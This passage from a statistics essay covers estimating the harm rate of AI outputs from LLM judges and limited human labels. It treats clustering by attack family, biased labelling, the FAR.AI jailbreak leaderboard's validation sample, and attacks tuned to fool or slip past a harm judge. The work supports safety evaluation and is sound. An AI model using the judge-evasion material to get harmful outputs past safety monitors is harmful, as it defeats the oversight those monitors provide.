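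They redrew the broadcasts 2,500 times for each setting, revealed between 5% and 95% of the labels, and calculated 95% intervals. They labelled whole broadcasts in one design and individually chosen frames in the other. Ordinary PPI++ intervals covered the true share only 25% to 54% of the time. The cluster-robust intervals were three to six times as wide and covered it 93% to 95% of the time, except in the whole-broadcast design with 5% of broadcasts labelled, where coverage was 88%.

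Spreading the labels over many broadcasts made the estimates much more precise. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points when 5% of the labels were available.

| Where the labels were | Labels only | With the judge, cluster-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Whole broadcasts | 3.18 | 1.36 |
| Frames spread across all broadcasts | 0.88 | 0.73 |

When the labels covered only a few broadcasts, the judge more than halved the error, because its scores supplied information about the other broadcasts. Spreading the same number of labels across more broadcasts, without a judge, reduced the error even further. Once the labels were spread, adding the judge reduced the error by only 17%, and by at most 5% when 15% or more of the frames had labels. Most of the remaining error came from which broadcasts were in the sample, which a judge cannot reduce.

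A developer with 500 labels and hundreds of attack families should therefore label one or two outputs from each family before labelling a third from any. Long sessions may be the exception, because a labeller who has to read twenty turns to judge the last one can label the other nineteen with little extra work. Broska and Howes note that their formulas leave out such differences in effort.

The optimal weight on the judge also changes. The usual PPI++ formula bases the weight on how well the judge's scores track the labels output by output, but with families it should depend on how well the judge's family totals track the label totals. With 5% of whole broadcasts labelled, using the ordinary weight raised the typical error from 1.36 to 1.61 points.

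These results assume that the judge was finalised without using the labelled set or the pool, as the face-recognition system was. They also assume that the families are independent and that which outputs are labelled doesn't depend on their content. If the developer fine-tunes the judge on the 500 labels, the theory no longer applies.

### Cross-fitting a judge on related outputs

The closest work on combining cross-fitting with related outputs is *Spatially Robust Inference with Predicted and Missing at Random Labels* (Salerno, Wu and McCormick, 2026), which studies predictions for places, where neighbouring places have similar outcomes. It divides all the units, labelled and unlabelled, into folds, scores each unit with a model trained without that unit's fold, and applies the weighted form of the correction. The same procedure, with each family kept whole in one fold, gave the correct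 4% when the judges flagged nothing. It is exactly unbiased for the pool rate if the developer draws the labels separately in each family with known probabilities, because a family's labels then don't affect the judge that scores it.

Places don't divide sharply into families, so Salerno and colleagues put a buffer around each fold and leave units inside it out of the training data. A developer could do the same with attacks by measuring how similar their texts are. But Salerno and colleagues warn that when text-like embeddings or other proxies replace true locations, both the correction and the tests for dependence may miss the real pattern. This could happen with attacks because two prompts can share little wording and still exploit the same weakness.

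They also found that cross-fitting adds a correlation of its own. All the units in a fold get their scores from the same fitted model, so they share its errors. A variance formula that measures agreement between neighbours wrongly counts these shared errors as spatial dependence, which makes the intervals unstable or too wide. Their correction subtracts each fold's average before measuring that agreement, then adds back the variation between the fold averages.

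The simulations sampled 600 locations from an artificial map and labelled a random fifth of them. When all the locations were drawn independently, ordinary cross-fitted PPI reached its nominal 90% coverage, even with strong spatial dependence. When 30 of the 600 locations (5%) were neighbours of a single point, coverage fell to 81%. The corrected intervals had 91% coverage and were 36% wider.

The difference was smaller on real data. Across five datasets with random labels, ordinary cross-fitted PPI averaged 89% coverage and the corrected method 93%. In all these tests, the main predictor was trained on separate data and only a small local adjustment used the labels in the sample, so they are weak evidence about a language model fine-tuned on a few hundred labels from red-teamers.

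Econometricians disagree about whether related units need to share a fold. The manual for *ddml* (2023), a Stata package for double machine learning, recommends assigning whole clusters to folds. This doesn't cause the kind of problem seen in the 7.2% estimate, because the package has no separate pool and each observation's prediction comes from a model fitted on the other folds.

*Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Chiang, Kato and colleagues, 2019) extends cross-fitting to data with two overlapping groupings. Red-team data often have this structure because testers try every template with every harmful request, and outputs that share either one may be correlated. Under this scheme, the developer fits the judge for each block of outputs only on outputs that share neither a template nor a request with the block. With five groups of templates and five of requests, the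 developer would need 25 judges, each fitted on 64% of the labels instead of the 80% usual in five-fold cross-fitting.

Balkus, Laith and Hejazi (2026), in *On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units*, argue that this is usually unnecessary. They prove that random folds remove the relevant bias in large samples even when units are correlated, as long as the correlation is limited and the fitted model converges to the truth quickly enough. In their simulations with two overlapping groupings, the scheme from Chiang and colleagues had much more bias and variance than random folds in small samples, but the difference disappeared in large ones.

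Balkus and colleagues' argument supports random folds when every family has labels, which agrees with the first of the four estimates. It doesn't support them when half the families have none. Every unit in their simulations has a known outcome, so the models never score a group that is missing from the training data. Their proof also assumes that no units are perfectly correlated, but attacks in some red-team families nearly are. They accept that the confidence interval must allow for the correlation whichever folds the analyst uses.

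Random folds are therefore the better choice for a developer who labelled individual outputs at random, with an ordinary standard error for the harm rate in the pool and a clustered one for the rate on new families. When some families have no labels, or when the developer wants to know how well the judge will perform on new attacks, all outputs from a family should go in the same fold, and only judges fitted without that family should score them. No published proof seems to cover clustered intervals for a fine-tuned judge with either kind of fold. If the fitted part is only a calibration layer, the developer can check the interval by resampling whole families and repeating the entire procedure.

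### When there are only a few families

Clustered standard errors are reliable only when there are many families, however many outputs each family contains. With few families, the standard errors tend to be too small, and *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50. For comparisons based on 11 to 20 clusters, it gives false-positive rates of 8% to 12% instead of the intended 5%.

Having fifty clusters does not guarantee good coverage either. The television setting with 88% coverage had about 113 labelled broadcasts, but they ranged from 3 to 438 frames, so a few long ones could dominate the estimate. In a related analysis, Broska and Howes compared the prime minister's screen time in two periods. Coverage fell to 81%, and one period had only about 15 labelled broadcasts. Their method has no correction for small samples.

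MacKinnon and colleagues compare three versions of the clustered standard error for regression. The most reliable is usually a jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate moves, though it can be too cautious. For a plain average over families, the three versions differ only when the families vary in size. The jackknife also shows the developer whether one family determines the result.

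When families are the same size, a simple alternative is to average the outputs in each family and treat the averages as the data, using a t-distribution instead of the normal. With ten families, a 95% interval then extends 2.26 standard errors on each side of the estimate instead of 1.96. This still works badly when nearly all the averages are zero, as they usually are when harm is rare. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) reports that no frequentist method designed for small clustered tests is readily available. It singles out a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, scattered around an overall rate. The result then depends partly on the assumed shape of that scatter, which is hard to check with only ten families.

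Exact binomial intervals need no such assumption if each family counts once. In the example, 2 of 50 families are harmful, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for new families runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. The normal interval based on the standard error of 2.8 points runs from below zero to 9.4%. When families are only partly harmful, Gaffke's interval can replace Clopper–Pearson because it also accepts averages between 0 and 1. This works for human labels or for a judge fixed in advance.

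Fitting a judge is also harder with few families. If only two of the 50 are harmful, there is an 18% chance that both land in the same one of five folds. The judge for that fold is then fitted on no harmful examples. The estimate stays unbiased, but it relies entirely on the human labels.

Finding no harmful outputs in a few families of attacks is weak evidence of safety. The 95% upper bound of 0.6% for 500 labels without any harm assumed that the labels were independent. If they come from 25 families, the developer can safely count only one label per family, which raises the upper bound to 11.3%. This bound holds however strongly the labels within a family are correlated, but it is too cautious if the correlation is weak. Lowering it to 1% would take 299 families with no harmful outputs, and labelling more variants of the same 25 attacks would not lower it at all.

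## When outputs were labelled because they looked harmful

The corrections so far rely on labels from randomly drawn outputs, but safety teams rarely choose what to read at random. At a harm rate of 4% and two minutes per response, a reviewer finds a harmful response about every 50 minutes when reading at random and about every four minutes when reading only flagged responses. Reviewers also favour outputs on which two judges disagree, because labelling those improves a judge the most, and outputs unlike any they have seen, because those may come from a new attack.

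Labelling outputs because they look harmful is a sensible way to find failures or train a judge. But using the same labels to correct a harm rate can bias the estimate, because the judge's average error on the outputs that reviewers picked can be far from its average error on the whole pool.

Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Patients who test positive on a screening test are more likely to get the definitive test, so a study of only patients with definitive results gives a biased estimate of the screening test's accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. It applies the idea to reviewers who check the answers a language model is least sure about and therefore see too few of its confident mistakes.

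### Half the labels on flagged outputs

Suppose the pool is 20,000 responses from the new model version, and the judge flagged 1,300 of them. The developer draws 250 flagged and 250 unflagged responses at random and sends them to the labellers, who find 133 harmful responses among the flagged and 2 among the unflagged.

The raw harm rate in the labelled set is 135 out of 500, or 27%. The ordinary correction does even worse. The judge flagged 50% of the labelled set, so the correction term is 27% − 50% = −23 points. Adding that to the judge's 6.5% flag rate on the pool gives a harm rate estimate of −16.5%.

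Cross-fitting does not correct this error. It removes the bias from using the same labels twice, because each fold is scored by a judge that was not fitted on it. But if the developer divides the 500 labels into five folds, about half of each fold is flagged, compared with 6.5% of the pool, so each fold's estimate is again close to −16.5%.

Weighting each label by one over its labelling probability corrects this. A flagged response had a 250/1,300 chance of being labelled, so each labelled one stands for 5.2 responses. An unflagged response had a 250/18,700 chance, so each labelled one stands for 74.8. The 133 harmful flagged responses therefore represent about 692 in the pool, and the 2 harmful unflagged ones represent about 150. The estimated harm rate is 841 out of 20,000, or 4.2%.

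The standard error is about 0.57 percentage points, and 87% of the variance comes from the unflagged group, where the estimate depends on two harmful responses among the 250 labelled. Finding one more or one fewer would have moved the estimated harm rate by 0.37 points. The exact 95% interval for 2 out of 250 is 0.1% to 2.9%, so the judge may have missed from about 20 to more than 500 harmful responses.

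Even so, this design saves labels, because without a judge the developer would need about 1,260 randomly drawn labels for the same standard error. The gain depends on how the developer divides the labels between the groups. The table shows this for 500 labels, with each group's harm rate unchanged.

| Flagged responses labelled | Unflagged responses labelled | Standard error, points | Chance of finding no missed harm |
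|---|---|---|---|
| 33 (as in a random sample) | 467 | 0.68 | 2% |
| 140 (lowest variance) | 360 | 0.52 | 6% |
| 250 | 250 | 0.57 | 13% |
| 400 | 100 | 0.85 | 45% |
| 450 | 50 | 1.19 | 67% |

With 450 labels on flagged responses and 50 on unflagged ones, the standard error is larger than the 0.90 points the developer would get by ignoring the judge and labelling at random. The developer would probably not notice, because two times in three none of the 50 unflagged responses would be labelled harmful. The usual formula would then give 3.5% plus or minus 0.3 points, an interval that excludes the true rate.

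Labelling equal numbers from each group works here because there are only two groups and harm is concentrated in the smaller one. It worked badly when Choi and colleagues used it to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from 200 labels, with the answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. Over 5,000 repetitions, the typical error was 4.56 points, because many labels went to confidence levels that the model seldom used. Labelling in proportion to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points, and ignoring confidence altogether would have given about 2.8.

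PPI++ without weighting by labelling probability gives 4.8% in the running example, which is surprisingly close to the true rate. Its weight on the judge is nearly the difference in harm rate between flagged and unflagged responses, so it roughly corrects for selection that depended only on the judge's verdict. It does not correct for selection within the flagged group, such as when reviewers start with the responses that look worst.

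### What the labelling probabilities have to satisfy

This is a case of the weighted estimator introduced earlier,

θ̂ = (1/M) × Σ [ f + (R/π)(Y − f) ],

where R is 1 for labelled outputs and π is the labelling probability. Over repeated draws R averages π, so R/π averages 1, the two judge scores cancel, and the human label remains. The cancellation needs every output in the pool to have had a known chance above zero of reaching a labeller, and a random draw to have decided which ones did. A rule such as "read everything that scores above 0.9" gives the outputs below 0.9 no chance at all, and no weight can make up for labels that could never have existed.

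A developer who fits the judge on selected labels needs both weighting and cross-fitting, because they solve different problems. The developer assigns all 20,000 outputs to folds, decides whether to label each one by a separate random draw at its recorded probability, and scores each output with a judge fitted outside its fold. That judge does not depend on the draw for the output it scores, so the scores still cancel. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove the corresponding result for separate labelled and unlabelled samples, which is that the cross-fitted estimate is exactly unbiased for any judge when the weights are known. A developer who instead labels a fixed number of outputs in each group, as in the example, should draw the random folds separately for unflagged and flagged outputs.

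Often nobody recorded the probabilities, and the developer has to estimate them afterwards, for example by modelling which outputs reviewers tended to open. The correction is then no longer exact. Let π̂ be the estimated probability and h the true chance that an output with given recorded features is harmful. For a judge and a probability model fitted on other data, the bias is

E[ (π/π̂ − 1) × (h − f) ].

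The bias is the average product of the two models' errors, so it is zero if either model is exactly right and small if both are nearly right.

Suppose the developer estimates that flagged outputs had a 25% chance of being labelled, when the true figure was 19.2%. Each labelled one then stands for 4 responses instead of 5.2. The judge's 117 false alarms therefore cancel too few of its flags, and the estimated harm rate rises from 4.2% to 4.9%. If flagged outputs were given a calibrated score of 0.532 instead of a verdict of 1, the estimate would stay at 4.2%, because the score's errors in that group average zero.

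The formula also assumes that, among outputs with the same recorded features, reviewers were no more likely to label the harmful ones than the harmless ones. An experienced reviewer who glances at a response before deciding whether to label it breaks this assumption. The resulting bias depends on what the reviewer noticed, and neither model includes that information.

### Letting the judge choose what to label

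A developer who controls the random draw can choose the labelling probabilities that make the interval as narrow as possible. Under Neyman's rule, an output's probability of being labelled should be proportional to the typical size (root mean square) of the judge's error on similar outputs. In the example, flagged responses should be 5.6 times as likely to be labelled as unflagged ones, which gives the split of 140 and 360 in the table.

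Zrnic and Candès developed this into active inference, in which a model's uncertainty about each output sets the labelling probability. For a judge that returns a probability of harm p, one measure of uncertainty is 2 × min(p, 1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. Outputs with confident scores get a low labelling probability, but a careful developer keeps it above zero.

The method relies on the judge being less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores can make the estimates noisy and the intervals wide. For a harm judge, the main danger is being confident that a harmful response is harmless. Suppose the judge is so sure of its 18,700 unflagged responses that each has a 0.1% chance of being labelled. About 150 of them are harmful, but 86% of the time the labellers would see none of those 150. When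 they did see one, it would stand for 1,000 responses and add 5 percentage points to the estimated harm rate. The estimate would still be unbiased, but of little use for a decision about one model.

A common safeguard is to mix the uncertainty-based labelling probabilities with uniform ones. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) replace the fixed mixture with a smooth curve from uncertainty to labelling probability, chosen to minimise the estimated variance within the labelling budget. Outputs with similar uncertainty get similar probabilities, so a few bad uncertainty scores have less effect.

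OPAL learns the labelling policy from data, and the judge may be learned too, which could reintroduce the problems of double use. Ma and Candès handle this differently depending on when labelling decisions are made:

- In a single batch, the policy uses the outputs and the judge's scores but none of the labels it is about to collect. They prove that the estimate is approximately normal in large samples even though the policy depends on the whole pool. If the developer then fine-tunes the judge on the new labels, they recommend cross-fitting it.
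- In a sequence, the judge and the policy can both change as labels arrive. The judge that scores output t, and the probability of labelling it, depend only on earlier labels. Given that history, both are fixed and the next draw is still random, so each term of the weighted formula has expected value θ. The order of labelling does the work that folds do in cross-fitting.

The sequential version needs a small minimum labelling probability. Without one, its budget rule can set the probability to zero when labelling has run ahead of schedule, because the rule caps the probability at the number of labels still available under a schedule that uses them evenly.

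Ma and Candès tested OPAL on chest X-rays from 19,596 patients, estimating how the odds of an enlarged heart differ between people under and over 40. OPAL's estimate was as precise as one from nearly three times as many random labels without a model. This was a larger gain than uniform or uncertainty-proportional labelling gave, and OPAL's 90% intervals reached their nominal coverage. None of the paper's applications is in AI safety, however. A third of the patients had an enlarged heart, whereas a harm rate of 4% or 0.1% leaves far fewer positive cases from which to learn where the judge goes wrong.

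Reviewers may also stop labelling once the estimate looks settled, or carry on until it looks good. An ordinary 95% interval no longer has 95% coverage under such a rule. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses a judge to help choose which outputs to label, and its intervals remain valid whenever labelling stops.

Pinterest has run a related design in daily production for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform estimates the share of views that go to policy-violating content. Each item's sampling weight is its number of views multiplied by a risk score plus a small constant, so even the lowest-scoring items can be sampled. New content without a score gets a typical one, such as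 the day's median. The risk score is used only to choose the sample, and dividing by the sampling probability removes its influence on the expected estimate.

Pinterest labels content with a language model that is checked against human experts, so the model's errors need correcting as well. Dobi and colleagues estimate its error rates on random subsamples from the same sampling design, because estimates from a validation set gathered for convenience would be inaccurate. They report the uncorrected prevalence while the false-positive rate is small, and apply the correction when that rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

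### The validation sample of the AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard did not sample this way. It counts universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that succeed on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. Three automated evaluators score each response, and an attempt counts as a success only if the scores pass all three thresholds. The published error rates, 2.3% false positives and 23.6% false negatives, come from 600 human labels.

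Timm and colleagues drew 400 of those labels from attempts on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, balanced between attempts the evaluators had called successful and attempts they had called unsuccessful. The other 200 came from a random audit of attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, where attempts rarely succeeded. They calculated both error rates from the pooled raw counts, 8 out of 354 and 58 out of 246, and did not report weighting them to represent the full set of attempts.

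Balancing the sample on the evaluators' verdicts matters most for the false negative rate. All 246 successful jailbreaks in the final labels come from the balanced 400 attempts, so the 23.6% rate describes a set in which the evaluators flagged about half the attempts. The balanced sample does allow a fair estimate of how often each verdict is right, for its mix of models and domains. Humans confirmed 188 of the 194 flagged attempts (97%) and found jailbreaks in 58 of the 206 unflagged ones (28%). If those two shares held across all attempts, the error rates would depend heavily on how many attempts the evaluators flagged.

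| Share of attempts flagged | Implied success rate | Implied false-negative rate | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 23% | 4.1% |
| 30% | 49% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 35% | 72% | 0.5% |

Timm and colleagues do not report the flagged share for the runs they sampled, so a reader can't tell which row is closest. A developer who used 23.6% in the misclassification correction could badly underestimate the success rate of attacks that the evaluators rarely flag.

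The human review of disagreements adds another selection effect. The reviewers relabelled the 84 responses on which the humans and the evaluators disagreed, without seeing either verdict. They changed 18 of those labels, which lowered the false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3% and the false-negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Nobody relabelled the 516 agreements. Some of those labels are presumably wrong too, and a review limited to disagreements can only make the evaluators look better. Relabelling a random sample of the agreements too, and weighting the results, would have fixed this.

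The human labels may also have influenced the evaluators. Timm and colleagues justify one evaluator's lower threshold, 0.5 instead of 0.75, by the breadth of its checklist, but they do not say whether anyone looked at the human labels when setting the thresholds. Choosing a few thresholds on 600 labels would be a mild form of double use, and I would worry much less about it than about the missing weights.

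None of this overturns the leaderboard's main finding, which is that random search found dozens of universal jailbreaks for the weakest models and none for the strongest. Missed successes make these counts too low, but it is harder to judge by how much. If the evaluators miss 23.6% of successes on every attack, an attack has to work on about 98% of requests for its measured rate to average 75%. Timm and colleagues argue that the errors do not affect comparisons between models, but their evidence on misses comes only from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit of the other two models contained no confirmed jailbreak, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the evaluators would miss one.

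### Labels from an earlier attack wave

The leaderboard also ranks Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the 600 labels are for responses from these models. Developers often do the same with their own judges, relying on labels from the last model version or the last wave of attacks because those labels already exist. Every new output then had zero probability of being labelled.

Reusing an old calibration therefore requires an assumption about the judge. *Causal Judge Evaluation* checks it with the transport audit, the test of average residuals described earlier, using labels on perhaps 50 to 200 randomly chosen outputs from the new system. If the test fails, the developer recalibrates on new labels or declines to report a level.

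Only one of the study's four audits failed. The calibrated judge rated responses from the system instructed to be unhelpful far too highly, with an average residual of −0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Every system received the same prompts, but this one gave a different kind of response, which changed what a given score meant.

The failure was smaller in a separate test where GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers to programming problems, with an average residual of −0.065. A developer who uses the newest model to judge its own outputs should expect something similar.

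A shift of 0.31 is easy to detect, but the shifts that matter for a harm rate are much smaller. With 200 fresh labels, as in the earlier check for double use, a shift must be about 3.7 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The harm rate could nearly double through misses alone and the audit might still pass. A developer who has collected the audit labels should add the average residual on those labels to the estimate, which is the ordinary correction with fresh labels, and report the wider interval.

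Weighting the old labels to resemble the new attacks cannot, by itself, replace collecting new labels. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that no method can guarantee a calibrated judge on new data without either labels from that data or an assumption about it. Their argument considers one kind of new output, of which a quarter are positive in one possible world and three quarters in another. The old labels and the new unlabelled outputs are the same in both worlds, so any method returns the same estimate, which must be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

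Like reweighting a red-team pool for deployment, weighting works only if each kind of output is as harmful as before and appears in the old data. Afrin and Shihab tested this with judges that graded correctness on eight tasks, from arithmetic to summarising. On artificial shifts where old and new outputs overlapped, weighting recovered nearly all of the possible improvement. On the real tasks it changed almost nothing, because there was almost no overlap: a simple classifier could tell the old task's text from the new one's almost perfectly. A new jailbreak template may be just as easy to tell from last month's.

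Calibrating the judge on a few labels from the new task was more reliable than reusing a calibration from the old one. Across 448 transfers from one task to another, a two-parameter calibration fitted on the old task made the judge's probabilities worse 34% of the time, while a one-parameter calibration fitted on 16 labels from the new task made them worse 9% of the time. Part of that gap comes from the simpler calibration, since the one-parameter version fitted on the old task made the probabilities worse in only 13% of transfers. The tasks had only 40 items each and a much higher share of positives than a typical harm evaluation, where 16 randomly chosen outputs would usually include no harmful ones.

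The misclassification correction still works when harm becomes more or less common. *Causal Judge Evaluation* varied the share of positive labels in the calibration set from 30% to 70% while the test set stayed at about 51%. The calibrated estimate was off by 14 points in either direction, but the misclassification estimate stayed within 0.7 points on average. A new wave of attacks is likely to change the judge's error rates too, which would remove this advantage.

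### Attacks optimised against the judge

Some attack waves change the judge's error rates, either deliberately or through selection. An attack program uses some signal of success, and the easiest one to get is the judge's verdict. The program then keeps whatever the judge flags, including its mistakes. If the judge has a false-positive rate of 2.9% and its false alarms are independent, it has a 95% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless responses from the target model to the same request. An attack that never works could therefore appear to succeed on nearly every request.

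When a judge is deployed as a filter, attackers select in the opposite direction, keeping the harmful outputs that it passes. Suppose a new wave of attacks raises the share of harmful responses among unflagged ones from 0.8% to 3%, while the flagged group stays the same. The true harm rate rises from 4.2% to 6.3%. The judge still flags 6.5% of the pool, so neither its raw rate nor an estimate that reuses last month's correction changes.

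Random labels from the current pool still give an unbiased estimate in both cases, because the weighted correction removes the bias of any judge, including one that attackers have learned to fool. But if the labelling probabilities depend on the judge's confidence, more labels are needed for the same precision, because successful attacks produce harmful outputs that the judge confidently marks as safe, and these are the least likely to be labelled. During a known attack on the judge, the developer should raise the minimum labelling probability or set the probabilities with a second judge that the attackers have not been able to query.

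### When nobody recorded the labelling probabilities

Suppose the 500 labels in the example came from reviewers who picked whatever outputs caught their attention, and nobody recorded how they chose. The counts are the same, with 133 harmful among 250 flagged outputs and 2 among 250 unflagged ones, but the weights of 5.2 and 74.8 are no longer justified.

The most reliable remedy is a fresh random sample, and the old labels still help. For the pool rate, the developer already knows the answer for 500 of the 20,000 responses and only has to estimate the rest. The estimate is

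θ̂ = (135 + 19,500 × estimated harm rate among the other responses) / 20,000.

Suppose the developer draws 75 flagged and 225 unflagged responses at random from the remainder and labels them. If the harm rates in each group are as before, the standard error would be about 0.63 points. Reading the 300 responses takes 10 hours. The developer can also use all 500 old labels to fine-tune the judge.

If the developer can't collect new labels, it can still put bounds on the harm rate. Choi and colleagues give the range compatible with the labels alone, found by counting every unlabelled output first as harmless and then as harmful. Here it runs from 0.7% to 98.2%. If the reviewers were good enough at spotting harm that the unlabelled outputs in each group are no more harmful on average than the labelled ones, the harm rate is at most 4.2%. That assumption is plausible for familiar attacks, but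 reviewers can't pick out a kind of harm they don't recognise.

A sensitivity analysis tests how wrong such an assumption would have to be to change a decision. This one keeps the harm rate of unlabelled flagged responses at 53.2% and assumes that the rate for unlabelled, unflagged responses is k times the 0.8% that reviewers found.

| k | Harm rate in the pool |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 4.2% |
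| 2 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 7.2% |
| 10 | 10.8% |

The estimate reaches the old version's 6% when k is about 3.4, which corresponds to a harm rate of 2.7% among the unlabelled, unflagged responses. To claim that the new version is safer, a developer has to argue that the reviewers overlooked less harm than that. The quickest way to settle this is to read about 110 of those responses, chosen at random, which takes under four hours. Finding no harm in them would rule out a rate of 2.7% at the 95% confidence level. But even if the true rate is 0.8%, the sample will probably contain at least one harmful response, and the developer would then have to label more.
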